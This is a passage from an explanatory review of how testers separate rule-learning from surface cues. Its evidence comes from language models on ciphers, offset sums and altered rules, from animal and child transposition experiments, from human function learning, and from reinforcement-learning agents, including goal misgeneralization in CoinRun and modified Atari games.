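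*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a paper mainly about a method for writing better prompts, has the newest results for all 25 shifts. Given a short task description and a request to think step by step, the reasoning model o3-mini decoded 98.4% of 625 words at its highest effort setting. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, decoded 79.5%, and the open model Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44.2%. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are much weaker than today's leading models, so plain ciphers of this kind are probably now too easy to tell strong models apart. The words were also fairly probable, so we can't tell from the 98.4% whether models still do worse when the answer is unlikely.

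Chen and colleagues also tested o3-mini with a different prompt, which asked for a strategy first, and it scored 24.6%. They attribute the low score to answers in the wrong format. A tester who had used only that prompt might have wrongly concluded that the model could not decode ciphers.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models, with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced each one. The strings encoded nothing, so no shift was a better answer than another, but all three models assigned much higher probabilities to some shifts. One of them, Gemma 3 4B, strongly favoured a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues think may reflect the shift of 3 in Caesar's cipher. A model that has to infer a constant from examples may therefore start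 with a preference for some constants, so it is worth testing several.

### Off-by-one addition

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a simple answer offset and examined how the model produced its answers internally. Without stating the rule, the prompt gives sums that are all too large by one, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and ends with an unfinished sum such as 3+3=. The model will answer 7 if it infers the offset and 6 if it uses ordinary arithmetic.

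They tested six openly available models on numbers up to 999. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The correct final answer never appeared among the answers in the examples, so a model could not succeed by copying one of them. All six models inferred the offset to some extent, and all improved with more examples. The two best, Llama-3 8B and Phi-4, were nearly perfect when given eight examples.

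Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B scored higher when Ye and colleagues removed the control against copying and made sure that the correct answer appeared in the examples. Without the control, their scores would have combined the ability to infer the offset with the ability to pick a likely number from the prompt.

Most of the detailed work tested Gemma-2 9B on single-digit numbers. The model answered 33% of these problems correctly after four examples and 86% after sixteen. Larger constants were generally harder, but it did well with plus or minus 10, perhaps because it reads numbers one digit at a time and adding 10 usually changes only one digit. Ye and colleagues also gave it single-letter ciphers, again with only examples to go on. It handled shifts of 1, 2, 3 and 13 and backward shifts of 1 and 2, but not the others. The familiar shift of 13 also stood out for GPT-4.

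### The components that carry the "+1"

A transformer processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Gemma-2 9B has 42 layers with 16 heads each, or 672 in all.

To find the heads responsible for the offset, Ye and colleagues ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the example answers. One prompt had ordinary sums, so the model answered 6 to 3+3, and the other had the shifted sums, so it answered 7. They then repeated the shifted run but replaced the output of one head with its output from the ordinary run. If this pushed the answer from 7 back towards 6, the head had helped to produce the "+1". By also tracing which heads fed into which others, they arrived at three groups and the following account of how they work together:

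1. At the equals sign of an example such as 1+1=3, the model has already prepared the ordinary answer, 2. The next symbol is 3 instead, and eight heads register the discrepancy there.
2. At the last equals sign, six other heads look back at the example answers, pick up this information and push the prepared answer up by one. Ye and colleagues call them *function induction heads*.
3. Four heads in the last two layers seem to settle the final answer, some favouring the ordinary sum and others the shifted one. Their exact role is the least certain part of the account.

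The six function induction heads each have a different effect. For an ordinary answer x, one mainly raises the probability of x + 1, and another raises the probabilities of all digits above x. Ye and colleagues inserted the outputs of these six heads and three weaker ones into an unrelated prompt, where the task was only to repeat a digit. Together, the outputs shifted the model's preference from that digit to the next one up.

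The researchers also disabled whole groups of heads by replacing their outputs with those from the ordinary run. The results for Gemma-2 9B with sixteen shifted examples were as follows.

| Heads disabled | Gave the shifted sum | Gave the ordinary sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 11% |
| The six function induction heads | 0% | 100% |
| The eight heads that register the discrepancy | 4% | 96% |
| Eight heads chosen at random | 89% | 9% |

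Setting the outputs of the six heads to zero had the same effect as replacing them with outputs from a run in which the answer was 6. The effect is therefore unlikely to come from the replacement outputs carrying the ordinary answer with them. The 18 heads on their own reproduced about 78% of the model's shift in preference from the ordinary answer to the shifted one, so other components must contribute too. Ye and colleagues found similar groups of heads in three other models, although the last group was a weaker match in one of them.

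### An ordinary sum with a shift on top

Gemma-2 9B thus seems to work out f(x) first, by whatever method, and then add c. Estimates of the model's preferred answer at each layer support this order, since the ordinary and shifted runs differ clearly only after layer 25.

There are only 100 pairs of single-digit numbers, so a model that passes off-by-one addition could have memorised all their sums, looked up "6" for 3+3, and then added one. A model that calculated the 6 would give the same answer. Success is therefore good evidence that the model can infer and apply a small shift, but very little evidence of how it adds.

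Ye and colleagues also tested this without arithmetic. They gave Gemma-2 9B multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics and history, and in the examples the marked answer was always one letter too late, so that B became C. On some subjects the model inferred this shift as well. Disabling the six heads cut its accuracy sharply, and disabling the three weaker ones too brought it almost to zero. The original answers must depend heavily on remembered facts, yet the model could still shift them. An answer offset can therefore detect a learner that only recites memorised answers, but not one that can also add the offset to them.

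A failure on the offset task is no easier to interpret. With its six heads disabled, Gemma-2 9B gave the ordinary sum every time and scored 0%. It could still add and had lost only the ability to shift the result, but the offset score alone would suggest that it could no longer add. A tester can detect such cases by recording the learner's wrong answers. If nearly all of them equal f(x), the learner has probably missed or ignored the offset, and the score is no evidence of how it computes f.

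### When the constant is the false rule

A constant can also be the surface cue. In base 8, the columns from the right count ones, eights and sixty-fours. Suppose a learner sees the solved example 57+46=125 and does not realise the numbers are in base 8. In base 10, the sum would be 103, so the learner might conclude that the rule is to add the numbers and then add 22. Ye and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that language models adopt this shortcut from in-context examples.

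To see when it works, compare adding in base 8 with adding the same digits in base 10. If the units add up to 8 or more, the base-8 method takes 8 away from the units column and carries 1 to the next column. Read as an ordinary number, that carried 1 is worth 10, so the written result goes up by 10 − 8 = 2. If the eights column reaches 8 or more, the method takes away 8 there, which reads as 80, and carries a 1 that reads as 100. This adds another 20. In general,

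correct base-8 digits = base-10 sum + 2 (if the units carry) + 20 (if the eights carry).

For 57+46, the units give 7 + 6 = 13 and the eights give 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so both columns carry and the constant is 22. The other combinations of carries have different constants. The last column of the table shows how often each combination occurs if all pairs of two-digit base-8 numbers are equally likely.

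| Columns that carry | Example | Base-10 sum | Correct base-8 digits | Constant | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60+16 | 76 | 76 | 0 | 24.1% |
| Units only | 25+16 | 41 | 43 | 2 | 13.4% |
| Eights only | 52+41 | 93 | 113 | 20 | 32.1% |
| Both | 57+46 | 103 | 125 | 22 | 30.4% |

The shortcut "add 22" therefore gives the right answer for about three problems in ten. If all the examples in a prompt carried in both columns, they would fit both the shortcut and the real rule, and only a problem with fewer carries would distinguish them.

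Ye and colleagues tested Gemma-2 9B on base-8 problems whose sums have two digits in both bases. The eights column never carries in these problems, so the right constant is always 0 or 2, and "add 22" always fails. They gave the model 32 solved examples each time and divided the test problems into three cases. In the first, nothing carries and the base-10 sum is already correct. In the other two, the units carry and the model has to add 2. Adding 2 changes both digits if the base-10 sum ends in 8 or 9, and only the last digit otherwise. The table shows how the model's answers differed from the base-10 sum, with the correct behaviour in bold. Each case had 100 problems, although the published counts for the last case add up to 97.

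| Case | Changed neither digit | Changed the last digit only | Changed the first digit only | Changed both digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry (60+16: 76 is correct) | **93** | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Carry, both digits change (13+35: 48 becomes 50) | 68 | 0 | 16 | **16** |
| Carry, last digit changes (25+16: 41 becomes 43) | 83 | **14** | 0 | 0 |

The model mostly gave the base-10 sum, whether or not that sum was correct. It made the necessary correction in only about 15% of the problems that needed one, and made an unnecessary change in 7% of those that did not. With the function induction heads disabled, it gave the base-10 sum every time in all three cases, so its few corrections depended on the same heads as the "+1". Ye and colleagues suggest that the model could infer a simple shift like +2, but not when to apply it.

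A single overall score would have hidden most of this. If all base-8 problems with two-digit sums are equally likely, 64% of them involve no carrying, so a learner that always gave the base-10 sum would score 64%. Weighting its scores on the three cases in the same proportions gives Gemma-2 9B about 65% overall.

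## Shifting the inputs: animals, people and game-playing programs

An answer offset keeps the original questions, so a learner can often recall its old answers and add the constant. An input offset can produce inputs for which the learner has no old answer. Psychologists tested animals with shifted inputs long before anyone tested computer programs this way.

### Choosing the larger of two squares

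Suppose an experimenter trains an animal to choose between squares of 100 and 160 square centimetres, with food always behind the larger one. The animal might have learned to choose the larger square or to go to the 160 square. To find out which, the experimenter offers squares of 160 and 256. Animals often choose the 256 square, even though they have only found food at the 160 square. Psychologists call this *transposition*. Both areas have grown by a factor of 1.6, which adds the same constant to their logarithms, so on a logarithmic scale the new pair is the old one with an input offset.

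The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler ran experiments like this with brightness and concluded that animals respond to the relation between the two stimuli. Kuenne (1946), in *Experimental Investigation of the Relation of Language to Transposition Behavior*, quotes his view that the roles of the stimuli depend "not upon their absolute qualities, but upon their places in the system".

Kenneth Spence replied in 1937 that an animal could choose the 256 square without any notion of "larger". Food at 160 builds a tendency to approach that size, and the tendency spreads to similar sizes. The lack of food at 100 builds a tendency to avoid that size, which spreads in the same way. A square's pull is the first tendency minus the second, and the animal goes to the square with the stronger pull.

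The strengths below are invented, but they follow Spence's scheme. Each row is one step up in size, with an area 1.6 times larger. The approach tendency is 100 at the rewarded size and falls to 82, 45, 17, 4 and 1 at one to five steps away. The avoidance tendency falls in the same way around the unrewarded size, but is four fifths as strong.

| Area (sq cm) | Approach | Avoidance | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|
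| 100 (no food) | 82 | 80 | 2 |
| 160 (food) | 100 | 66 | 34 |
| 256 | 82 | 36 | 46 |
| 410 | 45 | 14 | 31 |
| 655 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| 1,049 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,678 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This animal chooses 160 over 100, as it learned to do. It also chooses 256 over 160, by 46 to 34, so it passes Köhler's test. But it chooses the smaller square when offered 256 and 410, and again with 410 and 655, whereas an animal that followed the rule "choose the larger" would be right on every pair. With 1,049 and 1,678, the two pulls are so weak and so similar that its choice would be close to random.

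The model passes the nearby test because avoidance of the 100 square spreads more strongly to 160 than to 256. This moves the strongest net pull above the size that brought food, an effect called *peak shift*. Spence's explanation therefore depends on an assumption about the shape of the curves that describe how learning spreads to new sizes. If both tendencies halved with every step, the net pull would be 60 at 160 and 30 at 256, and the model would fail even the nearby test. When Pearce (2008) tested a later development of Spence's ideas on animals, the results supported it only after a change to its rule for the shape of these curves.

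### How far to move the pair

Both accounts predict success on nearby pairs, so only distant pairs can distinguish them. Kuenne reviews earlier experiments in which rats and chimpanzees chose between sizes one to five steps away from the training pair. At one step, they chose according to the relation far more often than chance, but the rate fell towards chance as the distance grew. In rats that chose by brightness, the rate also fell over the first three steps, but then levelled off or rose.

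The decline favours Spence's theory, since Köhler's did not explain why transposition should fail. It is weaker evidence for Spence's particular curves, because their most distinctive prediction is the reversal at middle distances, and Kuenne's summary of these experiments mentions only a fall towards chance.

Kuenne, Spence's student, suspected that young children learn as Spence thought animals do, and that older children use words such as "smaller". She trained 44 children to find a toy behind the smaller of two squares, which measured 37.8 and 68.0 square inches. The nearby test used squares one step smaller (21.0 and 37.8), and the distant test used squares five steps smaller (2.0 and 3.6). The children found a toy whichever square they chose in the tests, so they could not learn the answer from their mistakes. In the table, a child passed if he or she chose the smaller square at least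 nine times out of ten.

| Mental age | Children | Passed the nearby test | Passed the distant test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

If the oldest group had the rule and the youngest did not, a pass on the nearby test favours the rule by only 7 to 6, while the distant test separates the two groups completely. The oldest group's perfect score also shows that children who know what to do can handle tiny squares, so the size of the shift is unlikely to explain the younger children's failures.

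Whether a child stated the rule predicted the results well. All 17 children who stated it aloud during the experiment passed the distant test. Another 14 stated it only when Kuenne asked them afterwards, for instance by saying that the toy was "always in the little one", and 6 of them passed. The other 13 never stated it, and none of them passed. Some of these 13 had often mentioned that one block was big and the other little, but without connecting this to the toy. The experiment does not show that words caused the success, because the children who stated the rule were mostly older, and older children learned the task faster.

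Three children failed the distant test and a few seconds later told Kuenne the correct rule, apparently without noticing a contradiction. A learner's ability to state a rule is therefore poor evidence that it used the rule in its earlier answers.

Another bias, toward longer objects, can produce the same choices as the rule "choose the larger". In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats learned to approach an object of a certain length and later responded more strongly to an object twice as long than to the original. An animal with this bias would often pick the larger of two new shapes without comparing them. A simple control is to train some animals to choose the smaller shape, as Kuenne did with children.

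Later work has not clearly favored either side. Pigeons trained on several pairs of circles respond more to the relation than pigeons trained on a single pair, a result that neither Spence's theory nor the relational theories predicted. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* describes relational generalization as well established in people but still disputed in other animals.

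Researchers who study people now often measure responses to a whole range of new stimuli rather than just one pair. As *Is Generalization General?* explains, they usually take a response that peaks and then declines as a sign that people are judging by similarity to the training examples, and one that keeps rising beyond those examples as a sign that they are using a rule. In the table of invented strengths, the whole column shows the peak at 256, which a single test with 160 and 256 would miss.

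An offset of 1 was enough to expose the cue for squarefree numbers because adding 1 always switches odd and even. Similarity fades gradually, so the tester has to work out where the cue and the rule begin to disagree. The largest offset is not necessarily the best. With the invented strengths, the similarity learner chooses wrongly most of the time after a shift of two steps, but after a shift of five steps it guesses and is right half the time.

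### Predicting beyond the trained range

People often learn how one quantity depends on another, such as how a plant's height depends on the dose of a hormone. In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) argued that a test of whether people have learned the rule has to go beyond the range of the training examples. Within that range, a remembered example is always close to the new question, and its answer will be nearly right. Outside the range, the closest example is the one at the edge, so a person who only recalls examples will keep giving that example's answer, however far away the question is.

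In one experiment, 108 students learned to predict the level of arousal that an unknown substance would cause. On each trial, a horizontal bar showed the amount of the substance, between 0 and 100, and the student adjusted a second bar to predict the arousal, between 0 and 250. A third bar then showed the correct answer. All the training amounts lay between 30 and 70. One group learned a straight line, y = 2.2x + 30, another learned a curve that rose less and less steeply, and the third learned an arch, y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12.

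After 200 training trials, the students made 45 predictions without feedback, divided equally among amounts inside, below and above the training range. By the end of training they were off by an average of 2.4 units. They had little trouble with new amounts inside the range, where they were off by an average of 3.2. Outside the range, their predictions went far beyond any answer they had learned, in the direction of the correct function, but were consistently too low for the straight line and too high for the two curves.

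The arch gives the clearest comparison. The training answers ranged from about 177 to 210, but the correct answer falls to about 10 at either end of the test range. The next table compares three ways of answering with the average predictions of the 29 of 36 students who extrapolated at both ends.

| | Amount 1 | Amount 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer of the closest training example | 177 | 177 |
| Straight line continuing the slope at the edge of training | 80 | 80 |
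| Correct function | 10 | 10 |
| Students' average | 63 | 81 |

The average rules out simple recall, but it is much closer to the straight line than to the arch. A mixture of people who know the rule and people who barely extrapolate could also produce an average of 81, and some of the students did follow the arch almost perfectly.

### Stored examples and straight lines

DeLosh and colleagues then compared the students' predictions with those of four models. Two fitted a general formula to the examples, and a third only associated amounts with answers. The formula models extrapolated, but their pattern of errors differed from the students'. The associative model hardly extrapolated.

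The fourth model, called EXAM (for "extrapolation-association model"), matched the pattern best. It learns associations between amounts and answers, and then responds to a new amount as follows:

1. It finds the stored amount most similar to the new one.
2. It retrieves the answer for that amount and the answers for the stored amounts on either side.
3. It works out the slope between the neighbouring answers and extends a straight line from the stored example to the new amount.

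At the edge of the training range, where an example has a neighbour on only one side, the model calculates the slope from that example and its neighbour. EXAM can therefore make predictions far outside the range without ever forming a rule for the whole function. Suppose its last two examples from the arch are 68.5 and 70, with answers of about 181.5 and 176.7. The slope is about −3.2, so for an amount of 99, which is 29 units further on, the model predicts about 84.

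Extrapolation is thus good evidence against recall alone, but much weaker evidence that someone has found the function. If the function is a straight line and EXAM has learned its examples accurately, it will be right at any distance, just like a learner that knows the formula. If the function is curved, their answers differ, and the gap grows with distance. At an amount of 75, continuing the slope at the edge of the arch gives 160, while the correct answer is about 158. At 99, the two answers differ by 70.

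In a second experiment, DeLosh and colleagues told 24 new students to memorise individual pairs, without mentioning any relationship. The story was now about plant growth, and the arch was 20 units higher. The students' extrapolations were nearly identical in shape to those in the first experiment. The extra 20 units are an answer offset, which learners can learn during training.

### People who learn the same examples differently

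Of the 36 students who learned the arch in the first experiment, five extrapolated at the low end but not the high end, and two did not extrapolate at all. Those two gave answers from the edge of the training range, as the simplest recall model predicts, and no one could have told this from their answers inside the range.

McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues, in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, distinguished *exemplar learners*, who focus on particular examples and their answers, from *rule learners*, who try to find the regularity behind them. They classified people by how they extrapolated after learning a function, and found that the tendency to learn one way or the other was related to working memory capacity, the ability to keep information in mind while doing something else. If researchers report only an average, it can therefore describe a way of learning that few participants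 used.

Seow, who repeated one of McDaniel's experiments, reports preliminary evidence that some people discover a rule suddenly. Most models of function learning, including EXAM, assume that people improve gradually. If some learners switch from relying on examples to using a rule, a test given early in training may correctly show no rule in a person who discovers the rule half an hour later.

People who have learned the function can still extrapolate wrongly because of what they already know about the world. In Byun's 1995 dissertation, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, participants tended to fall back on prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after learning the training function very well. This is often sensible, because examples between 30 and 70 don't determine what happens at 99. A student who expects a drug's effect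 to level off at high doses, for example, has a reason to depart from the experimenter's formula.

### Moving the paddle and the coin

Video games provide similar tests for programs trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to get more reward, usually points. The programs below are mostly small neural networks trained on one game. They differ greatly from today's leading AI systems, and the oldest results are now of historical interest.

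In Breakout, the player moves a paddle near the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) used A3C, a leading method at the time, to train a program on the standard game. They then tested it, without further training, with the paddle a few pixels higher. It averaged 0.6 points when it received only the image, and 11.1 when it also received information about the objects in the image. The researchers' own system, which learned how objects affect each other and planned its moves, averaged 41.4 with the raised paddle and 36.3 on the standard game.

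The system's success shows that raising the paddle did not make the game much harder for a player that had learned how the ball, paddle and bricks interact. The conclusion about A3C is less secure. Kansky and colleagues do not report its score on the standard game, so readers cannot tell how much its score fell. They also trained it on only 200,000 frames, and a weak player would score badly wherever the paddle was. Its scores had a standard deviation of about 20 around the average of 0.6.

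In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs on many different levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random places. The programs still avoided the obstacles and ran skilfully to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

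The programs kept their skills in the new levels but used them to reach the wrong place, a failure that Langosco and colleagues call *goal misgeneralization*. Had the new levels simply confused them, they would have got stuck or died, so it is much less likely that they had learned to seek the coin but could not cope with the change. Moving the coin does not show whether they had learned to move right or to move to the wall at the right-hand end of the level, but further experiments favoured "move right".

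The raw score can hide this failure, since a program running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often a program that could not see the coin would touch it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the problem, reports that its standard program got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline program. The paper suggests that even this small difference may come from the standard program being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

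A few examples that separate the cue from the rule can change what a program learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, programs became much more likely to go to the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level. Other games needed more variety. In a maze where the reward was cheese near the top right corner, programs kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

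In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a program for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the trials they counted. This is an error only if we decide that the line was the goal and its colour was incidental. As with the stars and moons, the training examples did not settle which feature mattered.

### Making the game easier

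A program may fail a changed game because the new game is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to rule out this explanation by making games easier. They altered the computer memory of old Atari games, for example to stop the traffic in a road-crossing game or to remove the enemies from another. A player who has learned to cross a busy road should have no trouble when the cars are parked, so if the program fails, added difficulty cannot explain it.

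Pong, a simple form of table tennis, is the clearest example. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the opponent's position is a good cue to the ball's height. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that programs rely on this cue. In the changed game, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the program. The ball and the program's own paddle behave as before, so a program that tracks the ball still has all the information it needs.

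The table gives scores for three well-known methods (DQN, PPO and IMPALA) before and after several changes. A Pong score is the points won minus the points lost.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the program | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
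| Frostbite: floating ice blocks aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields 1 pixel to the right | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
| Space Invaders: shields 3 pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

The Space Invaders results again show how much the size of a shift matters. A more recent method, i-DQN, scored 3,225 on the original game and 3,853 with the shields moved one pixel to the right, but only 1,037 with them moved three pixels. Someone who tried only the smaller shift would have concluded that the position of the shields made no difference to i-DQN.

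Whether a change really makes a game easier is a question about players, so Blüml and colleagues tested people as well. More than 120 volunteers, at least eight per game, practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes of scored play and a changed version for another 15. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in a bank-robbing game where the change added police cars but also larger rewards, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. IMPALA, the sturdiest of the standard methods, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. (These figures subtract what a player pressing buttons at random would score in each version, since a change can make points easier or harder to get by luck.)

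The comparison favours people in several ways. They always played the original first, so practice may have raised their later scores. They could also learn during their 15 minutes with the changed game, while the programs could no longer learn. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 games partly because most programs did badly on the changed versions, so the results do not show how often programs fail on simplified games in general. None of this explains why a program that scored over 13,000 in Kangaroo scored zero once the dangers were removed.

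Such a collapse does not show what the program had learned. Punching monkeys earns points in Kangaroo, so removing them removes some of the available reward. Blüml and colleagues think that programs had learned to fight instead of rescuing the young kangaroo, which is the aim of the game. But a program can also score zero by getting stuck on a screen unlike any it has seen. Because the changed game is simpler, greater difficulty can't explain the collapse, but unfamiliarity could. The Pong result is easier to interpret because the researchers had a particular cue in mind and changed only that.

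Programs that receive a list or map of objects instead of raw pixels can partly test whether unfamiliar colours and shapes cause the failures. When Blüml and colleagues recoloured the player in a boxing game, the score of the ordinary PPO program fell from 99 to −1. Two versions given simplified maps of the objects scored 80 and 96 after the change, close to their original scores, so the new colour was enough to make the ordinary program fail. But programs that received objects still did badly on many changes to how a game worked, including the stopped traffic, so unfamiliar colours and shapes cannot explain all the failures.

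## Changing the rule by instruction

A tester can change the rule a language model must follow by stating the change in a sentence, and can leave the questions almost as they were. Blüml and colleagues had no way to tell a program playing the game Kangaroo that the monkeys had been removed.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) gave this kind of test its usual form. They write a task as f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of conditions under which the function f is applied. For addition, x is a pair of numerals and w includes the number base. The default conditions are the ones most of the training text assumes, such as base 10. An altered-rule task changes w but keeps f the same.

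In base 10, 27+62 is 89. In base 9 it is 100, because 7 and 2 make nine, which leaves 0 in the units column and carries 1, and then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again. A learner with a general method of adding in columns only has to change the number at which it carries, while one that has memorised facts about base-10 sums will get the base-9 sum wrong.

Wu and colleagues pair each altered-rule task with a comprehension check. For base 9, they ask which number follows a given one. If a model passes the check but still does much worse than under the default conditions, they conclude that its skill is partly tied to those conditions. That conclusion also requires the two versions of the task to be about equally hard, which is difficult to establish.

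### Eleven tasks

The four models tested date from 2023 and are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4, the strongest of the four, which was prompted to think step by step in every task except writing programs. Where a task had several changed versions, the table gives the range.

| Task | What changed | Default conditions | Changed conditions | Comprehension check |
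|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | 98.2% | 38.6–74.0% | 90–100% |
| Work out what a Python program returns | Positions count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Write a Python program | The same | 82.5% | 40.5% | As above, but 78.1% without steps |
| Find a sentence's main subject and verb | Word order | 76.0% | 66.0–70.0% | 95–100% |
| Decide whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
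| Turn compass directions into coordinates | Directions swapped, rotated or shuffled | 98.0% | 9.0–71.0% | 100% |
| Write code that draws an object | Object upside down or turned | 86.0% | 47.0–52.0% | 87–99% |
| Place the fingers for a guitar chord | Tuning of the strings | 42.5% | 10.0–25.8% | 100% |
| Name a given note of a famous melody | Key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
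| Complete a trio in the card game SET | Rule for one attribute reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 did worse under the changed conditions in all eleven tasks. The gap for subjects and verbs was small and could be partly chance, since there were only 100 sentences, but it grew to at least 20 points when GPT-4 answered without intermediate steps. GPT-4 still did better than guessing in most tasks, so some of its ability carried over to the new conditions.

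### Addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16

In base 9, as in base 8, sums without a carry have the same digits as in base 10, so a model that ignores the base still gets them right. The test must have contained few such sums, because Claude, answering without intermediate steps, got 99.8% right in base 10 but only 0.2% in base 9.

The next table gives GPT-4's scores in more detail. The examples in rows four to six were solved sums with the steps written out.

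| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Two digits, no steps | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Two digits, step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| The same, with 1 example | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| The same, with 4 examples | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 70.6% |
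| The same, with 16 examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| Four digits, step by step | 24.0% | 14.6% | 83.4% | 8.9% | 9.1% |

Misunderstanding the base explains only part of the gap. GPT-4 answered 90% of the base-9 checks correctly. If it had made errors 10% of the time in each of the two columns and otherwise added as well as in base 10, it would have scored about 80%, twice its actual score.

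Familiarity with a changed rule explains GPT-4's performance better than the rule's closeness to the original. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Wu and colleagues found the same with guitars, where GPT-4 did best with "drop D", a popular alternative tuning. It also did better when north and south were swapped than with any other change of direction, perhaps because some graphics software measures height downwards. McCoy and colleagues found a similar advantage for familiar shifts in ciphers.

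Sixteen examples closed the gap in base 8 and brought the other three bases to between 87% and 89%. Wu and colleagues think more examples probably wouldn't close the remaining gaps, because the improvement was levelling off. Base 9 did level off, gaining only 2.6 points between eight and sixteen examples, but base 11 gained 7.3. The examples also removed most of the advantage of base 16 over base 11. GPT-4 could evidently follow the general procedure after seeing it written out, though it often failed to produce it unprompted.

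Results on longer sums are harder to interpret, because any unreliable procedure loses accuracy quickly as the steps multiply. In a longer version of *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) report that accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases as the numbers grew, and they interpret this as a sign of memorised answers. But a learner that gets two columns right 38.6% of the time, with independent errors, will get four right 14.9% of the time, which is close to GPT-4's score of 14.6% in base 9. In base 10, GPT-4's accuracy fell further than this calculation predicts, to 83.4% instead of 96.4%. The very steep falls in bases 11 and 16, the bases that use letters as digits, need some other explanation.

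### Counting from 1 in Python

In the programming language Python, the first item in a list has position 0, so x[1] means the second item. Wu and colleagues told the models to use "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that positions start at 1, as they do in some real languages such as R. Sorting the words "ab" and "ba" by x[1] puts "ba" first in Python and "ab" first in ThonPy.

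GPT-4's accuracy at working out what a program would return fell from 73.5% to 24.8% under the new rule. It got 90.9% of the comprehension checks right, but a program can look up positions many times. If GPT-4 misapplied the new rule in 9% of lookups, about eleven lookups per program would account for the whole fall, and a short loop can easily perform that many. The check rules out a general failure to understand the instruction, but it does not show whether GPT-4 lacked the rule for evaluating programs or only forgot the new convention now and then.

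When models write programs, the measured effect of changing the rule depends on which problems are tested. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 164 standard problems, and its first-attempt success rate fell from 87.4% in Python to 68.2% in ThonPy. For 111 of these problems, the original Python solution also works in ThonPy, so a model that ignored the instruction could still succeed. On the other 53, the success rate fell by 42 points, from 82.5% to 40.5%. These figures imply a fall of only about 8 points on the 111 problems.

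### Chess with two pairs of pieces swapped

For chess, the models had to say whether the first four moves of a game were legal. In the altered game, knights and bishops swap starting squares. Suppose White opens by moving the pawn in front of the king. In ordinary chess, the bishop on the king's right can then move diagonally to the square the pawn left. In the altered game, the piece on the king's right is a knight, which cannot make that move.

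Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4 scored 87.8% on ordinary chess and 53.6% on the altered game. Guessing would score at least 53.6% in roughly one test out of twelve. GPT-4 answered all 120 comprehension checks correctly, so it could state where the pieces started. This is the clearest dissociation of the three because GPT-4 made almost no use of that information.

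The other three models scored between 48% and 61% on ordinary chess and about the same on the altered game. These small gaps are not evidence that the models learned a general rule, because they had hardly any skill at ordinary chess.

Across tasks, models that did better under the default conditions usually did better under the changed ones too. The longer version therefore describes reasoning and reciting as ends of a continuum. A default score is some evidence of how a model will perform under new conditions, although it can greatly overstate that performance.

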